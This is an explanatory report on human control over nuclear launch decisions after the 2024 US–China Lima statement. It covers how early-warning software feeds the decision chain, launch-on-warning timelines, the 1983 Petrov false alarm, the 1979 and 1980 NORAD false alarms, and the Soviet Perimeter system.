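# Human control over nuclear launch decisions and the 2024 United States–China statement

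## How a nuclear launch decision is made and where software enters it

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans, not artificial intelligence, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed nothing, and each government published its own account of the meeting. The sentence on human control in those accounts (the Lima statement) has no legal force.

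The Lima statement concerns the launch decision, which is the order to use nuclear weapons given by a head of state or whoever else holds that authority. Before anyone gives that order in response to an attack, satellites and radars detect something, computers turn the data into tracks on a screen, officers judge whether the tracks are real, and advisers present options to the leader. Software already has a part in nearly all of these steps. The main question about the statement is whether its promise about the order also limits the software used before it.

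The path from a first sensor signal to a launch has five stages: detection of a possible attack, assessment of whether it is real, advice to the leader, the decision, and execution of the order. Real crises would be messier. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, disputes the common picture of a rapid sequence in which each step triggers the next. It argues that even after warning of a large attack, a launch is one possibility and not the default.

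### The system behind the order

Every nuclear-armed state needs people, procedures, sensors and networks to carry warnings of an attack to its leader and orders to its forces. Together these are usually called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The American version has grown piece by piece since the 1950s, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats an estimate that it contains 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the "always/never" requirement that governs it. The forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, whatever the damage around them, and a weapon must never go off without one. These demands conflict because almost anything that makes a launch quicker or more certain also makes a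 mistaken one easier.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* lists the five functions of NC3 in US doctrine. Force management means assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the nuclear forces. Planning means writing and revising plans for using them. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces. Decision-making covers the review and consultation when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons. Force direction means carrying out the resulting orders, including orders to stop.

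These functions do not match the five stages exactly. Situation monitoring covers detection and much of assessment, force direction is roughly execution, and force management and most planning happen in peacetime. Decision-making is harder to place because the Pentagon definition that Cortino and Murphy give for it begins with "assessment, review, and consultation", so in American military usage the term includes the advice. The Lima statement does not define "decision", and a promise about the decision in this broader sense would cover much more than a promise about the president's order alone.

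### From sensor to launch

Infrared satellites are the first to detect a missile, picking up the heat of its engines within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track it through the middle of its flight. Software does much of this work. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes systems that compare incoming data with thresholds set by people, for heat or for a ballistic trajectory, and raise an alert without human approval when the data exceed them.

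People assess whether an attack is under way, but they rely on data that machines process. The Department of Defense divides the American warning process into four steps. In surveillance, sensors detect and report events. In correlation, staff and computers combine those reports with intelligence. In warning, operators look at automated displays and confirm them by voice with the sensor sites. In assessment, the commander of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, judges how likely it is that North America is under attack. By then, software has calculated where and when each missile will land and compared the tracks with intelligence databases to help distinguish a real attack from a false alarm. Analysts check these results. According to Saltini and colleagues, however, time is so short that preconfigured software does much of the calculation and flags what is most urgent, so it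 also influences what the analysts look at first.

The main safeguard at this stage is dual phenomenology, the practice of seeking agreement between two independent kinds of sensor. An infrared satellite detects heat and a radar detects a reflected radio pulse, so something that causes a false reading in one, such as sunlight, should not cause one in the other. Saltini and colleagues write that an American alert goes out only when at least two independent systems have detected the threat. The Department of Defense says more cautiously that two sources using different physical principles "help clarify the operational situation" and give the assessment its highest credibility. That wording describes a standard of evidence, not a mechanism that stops a warning from going further when only one sensor has reported. The practice also offers little protection against a fault in the computers that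 later combine the two streams of data.

The president gets advice on an emergency conference call with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the most senior US military officer) and other commanders. They report what seems to be happening and explain the options. According to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, the "football", the case that a military aide always keeps near the president, contains a book of prepared war plans. If there is enough time, the president can ask US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, to draw up a different plan.

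Much of the software at this stage, and some at the stage before, is decision support, meaning that it processes warning data, estimates what is happening or ranks options for a human who then decides. An everyday example is a car's navigation system, which works out several routes and their arrival times for the driver to choose from. According to Saltini and colleagues, Strategic Command and NORAD have programs that rapidly show leaders their options and the consequences. Tools of this type usually also let commanders run what-if scenarios.

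The prepared plans also rest on calculation. For each weapon and target, planners work out a damage expectancy, DE = PA × PD. PD is the probability that a weapon does at least the specified damage if it arrives. PA, the probability of arrival, is the product of the weapon system's reliability (WSR), the probability that it survives an enemy strike before launch (PLS), and the probability that it gets through enemy defences (PTP). A president choosing between plans is therefore choosing partly between the outputs of a model, as was true long before anyone proposed adding AI.

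A US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) traces this "sole authority" partly to the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief and partly to statute, including a law that lets the president have weapons delivered to the military for whatever use the president thinks national defence requires. Officers may question an unlawful order, but the Congressional Research Service expects such doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. The president confirms their identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit". Software makes no choices at this point, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article on the benefits and drawbacks of AI in nuclear forces, finds no serious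 proposal that it should.

The launch order passes down a human chain of command. It goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which prepare the weapons for the chosen option. Once a person has decided, preprogrammed systems rapidly compose the coded launch message, and missile crews verify that it is genuine before acting on it. The order cannot be called back after the missiles have launched, so discovering a false alarm at that point would not stop the strike.

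### Launch on warning and the thirty-minute budget

The system has to be fast to allow for launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed. American officials have often preferred the term "launch under attack" for much the same thing.

The planners' formula shows why launching early is attractive. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a missile in a silo has a 0.9 chance each of working, of getting through, and of doing the planned damage once there. If the president fires it before the enemy's warheads land, PLS is 1 and the damage expectancy is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If the president waits and only one silo in ten survives, PLS falls to 0.1 and the damage expectancy to about 0.07. Most of the pressure to fire early comes from silos because they cannot move, while bombers can take off and submarines can stay hidden.

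The flight time of an incoming missile limits how long the president has to decide on a reply. An intercontinental missile takes around 30 minutes to travel from Russia to the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a missile fired from nearer the coast might take half that. The first few minutes pass before satellites have a firm detection, and the last few are needed to launch the reply. The launch sequence for the Minuteman II, an older US missile, took less than five minutes, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. The assessment, the conference call and the president's decision have to fit between detection and launch.

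Estimates differ on how long the president would have to decide. Bruce Blair, a Princeton disarmament specialist and former launch control officer, put it at 10 minutes at most in an article in The Japan Times (2017). *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis's timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, leaves two or three minutes at best.

| Minutes, one missile from Russia | Blair, in The Japan Times | Lewis |
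|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 30 |
| Launch sequence for the reply | up to 5 | up to 5 |
| Left for the president | at most 10 | 2 to 3 |
| Remainder for detection, assessment and briefing | at least 15 | at least 22 |

The bottom row is calculated by subtraction, and neither man gave those figures himself. It suggests that they disagree mostly about how long people and machines need to establish that an attack is real. Faster software is appealing at the assessment stage because each minute saved there gives the president another minute to decide. For a missile that lands in 15 minutes, Blair's allowances leave the president no time.

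Chambers and colleagues argue that only a massive strike that looked likely to succeed would press a president to decide within minutes, and they rate such a strike as extremely unlikely. If an enemy aimed at only a few silos, the United States would still have hundreds of land-based missiles, as well as its bombers and submarines, and so little reason to hurry. Official policy has also kept some distance from launch on warning. A Reagan-era directive in the collection of the National Security Archive (2019) said that the United States would not rely on it in an "irrevocable manner", while leaving Soviet planners unsure what the country would do. Not every path to nuclear use starts with incoming missiles, and Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that in some scenarios leaders may have days or weeks.

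The ten-minute decision is therefore rare but possible. The forces, procedures and communications it would require exist, and Chambers and colleagues recommend keeping them for deterrence. To reassure readers about error, they say that officers recognised every past false missile warning before it came to a presidential decision on launching, which is true of the American alarms of 1979 and 1980. To reduce time pressure and make hasty launches less likely, they recommend measures that include better decision support. This would add software at the advice stage to help a president grasp the situation sooner.

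### Russia and China

Russia's arrangements resemble the American ones more than China's do. Saltini and colleagues describe both as vast, decades-old systems that link hundreds of sites, satellites and aircraft to a single decision-maker. Both countries keep missiles ready to fire within minutes; an older policy brief, *Taking Nuclear Missiles Off Hair-Trigger Alert*, put the number at roughly 900 weapons each. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 occurred in a system that left just as little time to decide.

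Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has declared that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons, a pledge the United States has never made. A government that intends only to retaliate, and trusts that enough of its weapons will survive an attack, can wait until warheads have landed before it decides anything, so it has little need for early-warning satellites. But the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) reported that the Chinese military had begun to argue for putting missiles on alert and building a system to detect incoming attacks. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) includes early warning, command and control, and decision-making among the areas where China wants to apply military AI. It also cites Chinese analysts who worry that AI will shorten decision times and produce wrong assessments from poor data.

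Launch on warning need not break a no-first-use pledge, since the other side has already fired. But it moves the launch decision from after a detonation to before one, when the evidence is sensor data and software's interpretation of it. If China completes its shift to launch on warning, what software may do before the decision will matter in Beijing much as it does in Washington. Saltini and colleagues add that China can adopt new technology quickly because its NC3 system is simpler and has no Cold War equipment to retrofit.

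### Rules, learning machines and the person in the loop

Most computers in the nuclear forces run conventional programs. A programmer wrote the rule, such as the heat reading above which a satellite's data count as a possible launch, and an engineer who wants to know why an alarm went off can in principle trace the steps back to it. In machine learning, nobody writes the rule. The program adjusts a vast number of internal values, its parameters, until it reproduces the patterns in its training data, and then applies those patterns to new cases. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* stresses that people cannot in general read those values as reasons. Anyone who asks why such a program classed a track as a missile may get a statistical answer but not a causal one. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so the program would have to be trained on tests and simulations.

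Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are machine-learning systems trained on a large fraction of the text on the internet. Because they produce fluent prose, they can draft an assessment or write an argument for an option, which a heat threshold cannot do. Auto-complete in word processors, a simpler related tool, almost certainly helps nuclear staffs write routine reports, and this use is uncontroversial.

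Outsiders do not know how far machine learning has entered NC3. In July 2025 Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that advanced AI was being integrated. Two months later Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Saltini and colleagues based part of their argument on OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships with American nuclear weapons laboratories, which are not part of the warning network, so Shanahan's view seems safer for that date. Machine learning is moving closer to NC3, however. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) describes present early-warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the results, but also reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force.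 Strategic Command has also announced plans to use AI in decision support.

The usual answer to such worries is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a system cannot complete an action until a person approves it. A banking app works this way when it holds a payment until the customer presses "confirm". Requiring approval does not ensure that the person has independent grounds for giving it, and people who use reliable machines tend to stop looking for such grounds. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag, as when someone sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spelling checker did not underline it.

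*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a thought experiment in which a chain with no people in it turns satellite and radar data into a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. Because the leader still decides, there is a human in the loop, and the arrangement would satisfy a promise of human control over the launch decision. Yet the leader knows nothing about the attack except what the system has supplied. Presidents have always depended on a chain they cannot check in the time available, but today's chain includes a NORAD commander who can doubt the screen, telephone a radar site and ask what else is going on in the world.

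AI can also affect the information a president receives without being part of NC3. Shanahan considers language models an underestimated risk for this reason. An analyst may use one for an intelligence summary unrelated to nuclear weapons, and the summary may then feed into a broader assessment and from there into nuclear planning, without a label showing its origin. The people on the conference call might not know that AI was involved. Shanahan wants national security leaders to at least require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind the nuclear options.

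## The Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the American alarms of 1979 and 1980

Warning systems gave officers false alarms decades before language models existed. On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites reported American missiles in flight when there were none, and a lieutenant colonel, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Advocates of keeping a human in the loop often cite Petrov as proof that it works. American computers had raised similar alarms in November 1979 and June 1980. The American alarms are less famous but easier to study, because the United States has declassified many of the memos officials wrote at the time.

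### The night of 26 September 1983

Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. Forden, Podvig and Postol explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that the bunker's job was to validate any satellite warning of a surprise attack and then forward it to the main early-warning command centre. Petrov therefore worked at the assessment stage, several levels below anyone who could order a launch.

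The new Soviet infrared satellites, a system called Oko, were meant to give the country's leaders more time. Radars around the edge of the country could detect warheads only once they had risen above the horizon, which left perhaps 15 minutes for a decision. Oko could extend the warning to perhaps 30 minutes. Its nine satellites, in elongated orbits, monitored the American missile fields in turn. The Soviet Union had made them part of its command system only that year.

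Shortly after midnight, the alarm in the bunker went off. *Hitting the Books*, an extract from Imbrie and Buchanan's 2021 book on AI and security, reports that the screen flashed "launch" for a single missile, and that the message changed to "missile strike" after the system reported two more missiles and then another two. The computer gave the attack its highest confidence rating. The label was "High Reliability", according to *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, The Independent's review of the book in which Hoffman, an American journalist who interviewed Petrov, reconstructed the night.

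Accounts disagree about what the rules required next. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical essay from a Russian think tank, says the duty officer only had to report the alarm to the main centre. Staff there compared it with data from other sensors and, if those confirmed the launches, informed the supreme commander and the minister of defence. On this reading, analysing the alarm was not Petrov's job, which is hard to reconcile with the description of a centre that validated warnings. Forden and colleagues think the alarm may have gone to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov's later account suggests that its officers were calling him for more information. If so, he could not hold the alarm back and could only tell the officers whether to believe it.

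Petrov told the news agency TASS, in an interview that the PIR Center quotes, that he phoned his command two minutes later to report a false alarm and a computer failure. His main reason, according to Physics Today, was that the system had reported only five missiles, and he expected the United States to start a nuclear war with a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. He was still not certain. "I had a funny feeling in my gut," RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, quotes him as saying.

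The radar evidence cannot have counted for much when Petrov made that call. The radars could see a missile only for about the last 15 minutes of its flight, so they would have shown nothing for the first 15 minutes of a real attack too. If Petrov really called after two minutes, he was relying on the small number of missiles and his low opinion of the equipment, and the empty radar screens supported him only later. Soldiers watching monitors in the bunker may also have given him evidence. But the PIR Center points out that in some interviews Petrov said the rules forbade him to use their observations, and in others that their failure to confirm a launch helped him decide.

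### Sunlight on high clouds

Forden and colleagues worked out a probable cause from the positions of the satellite and the sun. The satellite on duty, Cosmos 1382, was close to the highest point of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up. A straight line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, would have led to the sun.

Soviet designers had anticipated trouble from sunlight, so they had the satellites view the missile fields at a shallow angle, through enough air to absorb most of the infrared light reflected from the ground. High clouds sit above much of that air. They normally scatter sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one satellite. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that clouds acted as mirrors, and the reflection looked like a missile's exhaust. As different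 clouds began to catch the light, the computer counted new launches. Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, since they infer the clouds over Montana from the false alarm itself. According to RFE/RL, a program meant to filter out such reflections also failed.

The five reports looked like mounting evidence of an attack, but they all came from one satellite with one fault, so the later ones added almost nothing to the first. The next year, to get a second view of the American missile fields, the Soviet Union apparently began to keep a satellite in geostationary orbit over the eastern Atlantic, where it stays above the same spot on the equator. It viewed the fields from a very different angle than the earlier satellites, so at least one of the two views would always be free of reflections. Engineers also changed the hardware and software to screen out such events.

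RFE/RL reports that Petrov's superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him over paperwork and reassigned him. Petrov believed that the investigators wanted to blame human error to avoid admitting that the authorities had rushed a flawed system into service.

### How close the 1983 alarm came to war

Petrov is usually credited with preventing a nuclear war, but Hoffman's reporting, which did much to spread the story, supports a narrower claim. The Independent's reviewer took from it that the Soviet Union would have readied missiles for launch, a step well short of firing them, if Petrov had not stayed calm. *The Man Who Saved the World*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says that his decision may have prevented a nuclear war, and an article on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, repeats a description of it as "the most important decision of all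 time".

Pavel Podvig, one of the three people behind the sunlight explanation, also wrote *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002), a technical study of the Soviet radars and satellites. He helped Hoffman with documents for the book, sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account and thinks that Petrov made a good call under stress. But he does not believe that the call averted a war. In his view, the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning in 1983, and its geography made that more or less impossible anyway. It planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. An alarm could lead the General Staff to issue a preliminary command that readied its forces to retaliate, but the missiles would launch only after the system had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

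Podvig also points out that at least three command centres above Petrov would have assessed the alarm, those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. He is certain that somebody there would have recognised it as false. But he concedes that nobody knows what would have happened had Petrov confirmed the alarm or kept quiet, and that Petrov did not know either.

Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, disagreed with Podvig about Soviet policy. In a 2014 essay, Blair wrote that the Soviets had followed the United States in adopting launch on warning, and called the policy accident-prone. If the Soviets had already adopted it by September 1983, a false alarm with the system's top rating was much more dangerous than Podvig allows. The two may disagree partly because they are describing different dates. Podvig agrees that during the 1980s the Soviet Union was working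 towards a quicker option, in which it would fire some missiles while the first enemy warheads were landing. Podvig's case is more detailed, and Blair made his remark in passing. But Soviet leaders were frightened, and might not have followed their official strategy. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that in 1981 the KGB's chairman made it the agency's main objective not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. In 1983 senior figures feared, to varying degrees, that the West would strike first under cover of a NATO exercise.

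The PIR Center goes further than Podvig, quoting Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general, who says that the satellites were still in trial operation and not yet connected to the system for controlling the forces. If he is right, the alarm could not have triggered anything by itself. His statement conflicts with Forden and colleagues, who write that the satellites had joined the command system that year. The essay also plays down the night as routine, but the authorities do not seem to have treated it that way. Podvig cites a semi-official Russian history according to which the minister of defence had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer.

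The public record does not show what the officers of the General Staff saw on their own screens, whether they considered the preliminary command, or whether anyone woke the Soviet leader. Forden and colleagues could not establish who held launch authority at the time. The claims that Petrov saved the world and that little was at stake both depend on these missing facts, though Podvig's position is the most plausible given what is known.

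### Test data on a live system, November 1979

American officers dealt with ambiguous warnings so often that they had a fixed, escalating series of conference calls for them. After the alarms of June 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater reported to the Senate Armed Services Committee how often the military had used each kind of call (*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, 1980).

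| Conference | Who takes part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference | Duty officers at four command posts | 3,703 routine; 147 to evaluate possible threats |
| Threat Assessment Conference | Adds senior officials such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 4 |
| Missile Attack Conference | Adds the president | 0 |

The four command posts were NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command in Nebraska (which ran the bombers and land-based missiles), the Pentagon's command centre, and a backup centre in Maryland. Officers called four Threat Assessment Conferences, about one for every 37 possible threats. Only one followed a real launch, in March 1980, when a Soviet submarine crew on exercise fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands and the predicted landing area of one was unusual.

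On 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and set off an alarm. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, that the radar had indicated "with high confidence" a submarine-launched missile heading for the sea off Oregon. Odom wrote that the rules required the Pentagon's duty officer to start an emergency call that included Brzezinski, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officers considered making the call but did not. They were right that there was no missile, but they had departed from procedure, as the PIR Center says Petrov did four years later.

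On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack that staff were using to test NORAD's new computers got into the live warning display. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that it looked like an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos, and that it appeared at all four command posts. According to a later posting by the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

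Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained to President Jimmy Carter what stopped the alarm, in a report included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some data directly from the satellites and radars, bypassing NORAD's computers, and within 60 seconds their officers noticed that these data did not match the display. The satellites were working normally and had detected none of the launches shown. The display also showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars that should have detected them had not. The Pentagon had called a Threat Assessment Conference, whose members judged the attack spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. No one convened a Missile Attack Conference.

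By then, ten fighters had taken off in response to the alarm, and so had the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. But Carter wrote on the report that this had been a serious mistake and that he should have heard about it immediately, according to the notes in the US State Department's *National Security Policy*. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called the explanation an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball".

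The cause never became much clearer. Early press reports said that someone had loaded the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), the general in charge of NORAD, reported after four months of testing that engineers could not reproduce the failure, and that a person, a computer or both might have been responsible. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests but had not received one for lack of funds. Brown told Carter that the episode was reassuring overall because human judgment could override the machine. He wrote that the system corrected its errors before they could spread dangerously.

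### A faulty chip, June 1980

Seven months later NORAD's computers again sent out false attack warnings. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to check that its lines to them were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A chip failed in the small computer that assembled the message, and the computer began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and did not show the false numbers, so its officers could not see what the system was sending to the other command posts.

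On 28 May, false missiles appeared for about six seconds, 2,020 at Strategic Air Command and 9,000 at the backup centre, and the only response was a technical investigation. The alarm of 3 June lasted half an hour. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructed the following sequence from the declassified documents, which disagree on some points.

| Eastern time | Screens | People |
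|---|---|---|
| 02:25 | Strategic Air Command: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | By one account, phone NORAD, which sees no launches |
| 02:27 | | Bomber and tanker crews run to their aircraft and start the engines |
| About 02:29 | Display clears | Crews shut down the engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | Strategic Air Command: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 02:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
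| 02:39 | | Pentagon calls a Missile Display Conference |
| 02:49 | | Pentagon raises it to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 02:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | | NORAD formally reports no attack |
| 02:58 | | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Hart and Goldwater's interviews suggest that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the alarm was false. The sensors had detected nothing. The numbers did not fit the pattern of any plausible attack, and they differed from post to post. According to Brown's memo, *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980), one screen at one point showed 220 missiles that had all already landed.

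It is therefore odd that the alarm kept escalating for so long. Podvig estimates that NORAD had told the others at least twice that there was no attack before the Pentagon called its more senior conference. Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer raised the level to end the incident and make sure everyone knew the alarm was false. Podvig finds this far too generous and thinks there was no good reason to hold even the lower-level call. The higher-level conference prompted Pacific Command to launch its command plane. According to a Pentagon fact sheet in the National Security Archive, the president's command plane in Washington taxied into takeoff position before a senior officer told its crew to stay there.

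Either the alarm of 3 June 1980 or the one in November 1979 nearly led to a call to President Carter. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* quotes the story from a memoir by Robert Gates, later secretary of defense. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979. But Gates heard the story second-hand, and its details fit 3 June 1980 at least as well. The June alarm began in the middle of the night, one display showed 2,020, and Odom later wrote that he had listened to the conference call.

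On 6 June false missile warnings appeared again while NORAD was running its computers as they had been on 3 June to find the fault. Engineers had added a program to catch a repeat of the error, but it failed. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo of the same day, records that NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays and that the matter did not reach the level of a Threat Assessment Conference. The bomber alert still lasted 17 minutes. Podvig finds it hard to see why anyone sounded it at all, since by then everybody knew that the system was producing errors.

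Brown's tone had changed since November. He told Carter that the new incidents further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious", though he still trusted the human safeguards. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had in no way come close to nuclear war. The repairs gave NORAD a display of what it was sending to the other posts and a filler message that no longer looked like an attack. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been instructed to alert the crews at any sign of attack, but now, in most conditions, first had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors'.

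### Where the fault lay and who could see it

In 1995 an alarm did reach a head of state. On 25 January Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar operators, who took the rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile. By most accounts President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open before his officers established that the rocket was flying away from Russia. Analysts disagree about how seriously he took the threat.

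In these three cases, the check that worked depended on where the fault was. In June 1980 the sensors and NORAD's analysis were sound and the error arose in transmission, so anyone who looked at the sensor data directly or telephoned NORAD could find it. In November 1979 NORAD's display was wrong, but the direct sensor feeds to the other posts were correct. In 1983 the false signal came from the satellite itself, so there was no correct version of its data to check. The only independent instrument, the radar, could not confirm or rule out an attack for another quarter of an hour, and Petrov had to rely on his beliefs about how Americans would start a war.

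Petrov's belief that a real attack would be massive was weaker evidence than the American comparisons. It would have failed in November 1979, when the American screens showed a massive attack. It could also have failed in 1983. Blair describes secret American studies which concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill the leaders in Washington and cut off their means of ordering a reply. Soviet leaders feared a similar attack on themselves. Five missiles might have been the start of one, and Petrov would have judged them a malfunction.

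The American officers had a better method because their equipment gave them two separate sources of information about the same sky. Software that merges all sensor data into one assessment could remove that advantage unless officers can still see the separate feeds. Podvig asks readers to imagine that the display in June 1980 had shown a situation report from a sophisticated AI program instead of a row of numbers. In that case, calling NORAD might not have settled anything, because the people there might not have known how the program had reached its conclusion.

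### The argument from Petrov

Petrov saved the world only if everyone above him would otherwise have accepted the false alarm. Another officer might well have passed the alarm on, and under the rules as the PIR Center describes them, a conscientious one would have done so without comment. The alarm would then have gone through the three higher command centres. All three would have started from the same satellite report with the same top rating, so their mistakes would not have been independent. If, for illustration, each centre had a one-in-ten chance of accepting a false alarm, all three would accept it once in a thousand times if their mistakes were independent, but once in ten times if whatever persuaded one always persuaded the others. The number of people in a chain therefore matters less than whether they have different evidence. Petrov's phone call gave the higher centres different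 evidence, in the form of a reason to doubt the machine, and this is probably the fairest measure of what he contributed.

The other officers in these incidents could not have launched anything either, so a pledge that covers only the launch order would not protect posts like theirs.

It is harder to say how reliable such people are, because the record would contain only alarms that ended well even if human checks were quite poor. If officers had had only an even chance of judging each of the four Threat Assessment Conferences of 1979 and 1980 correctly, they would still have got all four right one time in 16. A serious mistake might have led to a war, and the senators' report on the alarms might never have been written. The officers' chances were almost certainly better than even, but the reason to think so is that the documents show they spotted the errors within minutes, not that all four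 alarms ended well.

The files record a fair number of smaller mistakes, none of which led to war. Officers raised the level of a conference about an attack that none of them believed was real. Pacific Command's plane took off because of that conference, after NORAD had judged the data false, and stayed up for several hours. Strategic Air Command alerted its bombers a second time in response to an error it already knew about. In each case people were following procedures written for a surprise attack. Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees nothing, and that the assumptions built into the procedures matter more than whether the technology is old or new. Hart and Goldwater had examined the same events and found that the human part of the system had worked properly. Both conclusions are defensible, because the officers judged the data correctly but still let the procedures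 continue.

The timing of the American alarms was also lucky. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose criticism the Archive summarises, argued that they could have gone much worse during a crisis with Moscow or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. Such an overlap was plausible, because the four Soviet submarine missiles that led to a conference in March 1980 flew only eleven weeks before the chip failed. If those missiles had flown on the night of 3 June, the officers would have lacked their best evidence that the alarm was false, which was that the sensors had detected nothing.

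Petrov doubted the satellites partly because they were new. An officer who had received accurate reports from the same system for ten years would have had less reason to doubt its warning. Frequent false alarms are also dangerous, because they teach people to ignore warnings. Brown recognized this danger in June 1980, when he promised Carter that he would not let the repeated errors cause the military to disregard a real attack.

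## Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership was killed

The officers who dealt with the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 could all telephone someone, but Soviet planners also prepared for an attack whose first warheads killed the leaders or cut their links to the forces. They built Perimeter, which many writers call Dead Hand, to pass a launch order to whatever missiles had survived. The people who worked on it disagreed about how automatic it was, although in popular legend it would have destroyed the world by itself. Whether a human would have controlled the decision to launch depends on how automatic it was.

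Viktor Surikov, a Soviet missile specialist, told the American researcher John Hines in 1993 that well-informed Soviet leaders preferred to strike first because they doubted their missiles and communications could survive an American strike and still answer it (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon). But Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin forbade even discussing a pre-emptive strike, and political leaders later pressed the military to make retaliation workable, according to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009). One result was the command rocket, which carries a radio transmitter to broadcast launch orders in flight.

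### How the order would travel

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed the procedure from interviews with Russians who had designed and run the system, and American officials confirmed key details. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military command, switches the system on by sending a message from its war room under Moscow to a radio bunker about 40 miles to the south. The message includes part of the codes that normally keep lower ranks from launching anything. The bunker can then issue a valid launch order without further help from Moscow.

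Instruments there monitor whether contact with the General Staff has broken and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby. Surikov listed seismic, light and radiation sensors. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a study of automated nuclear threats, lists radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. Requiring both a loss of contact and a nearby explosion makes sense because a broken cable can also cut off contact, and a General Staff that can still be reached after an explosion can give the order itself.

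If both conditions hold, the equipment composes a launch order that includes the codes and sends it through a buried antenna to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. The rockets launch automatically and fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order. The nuclear missiles that receive it can launch without action by their crews.

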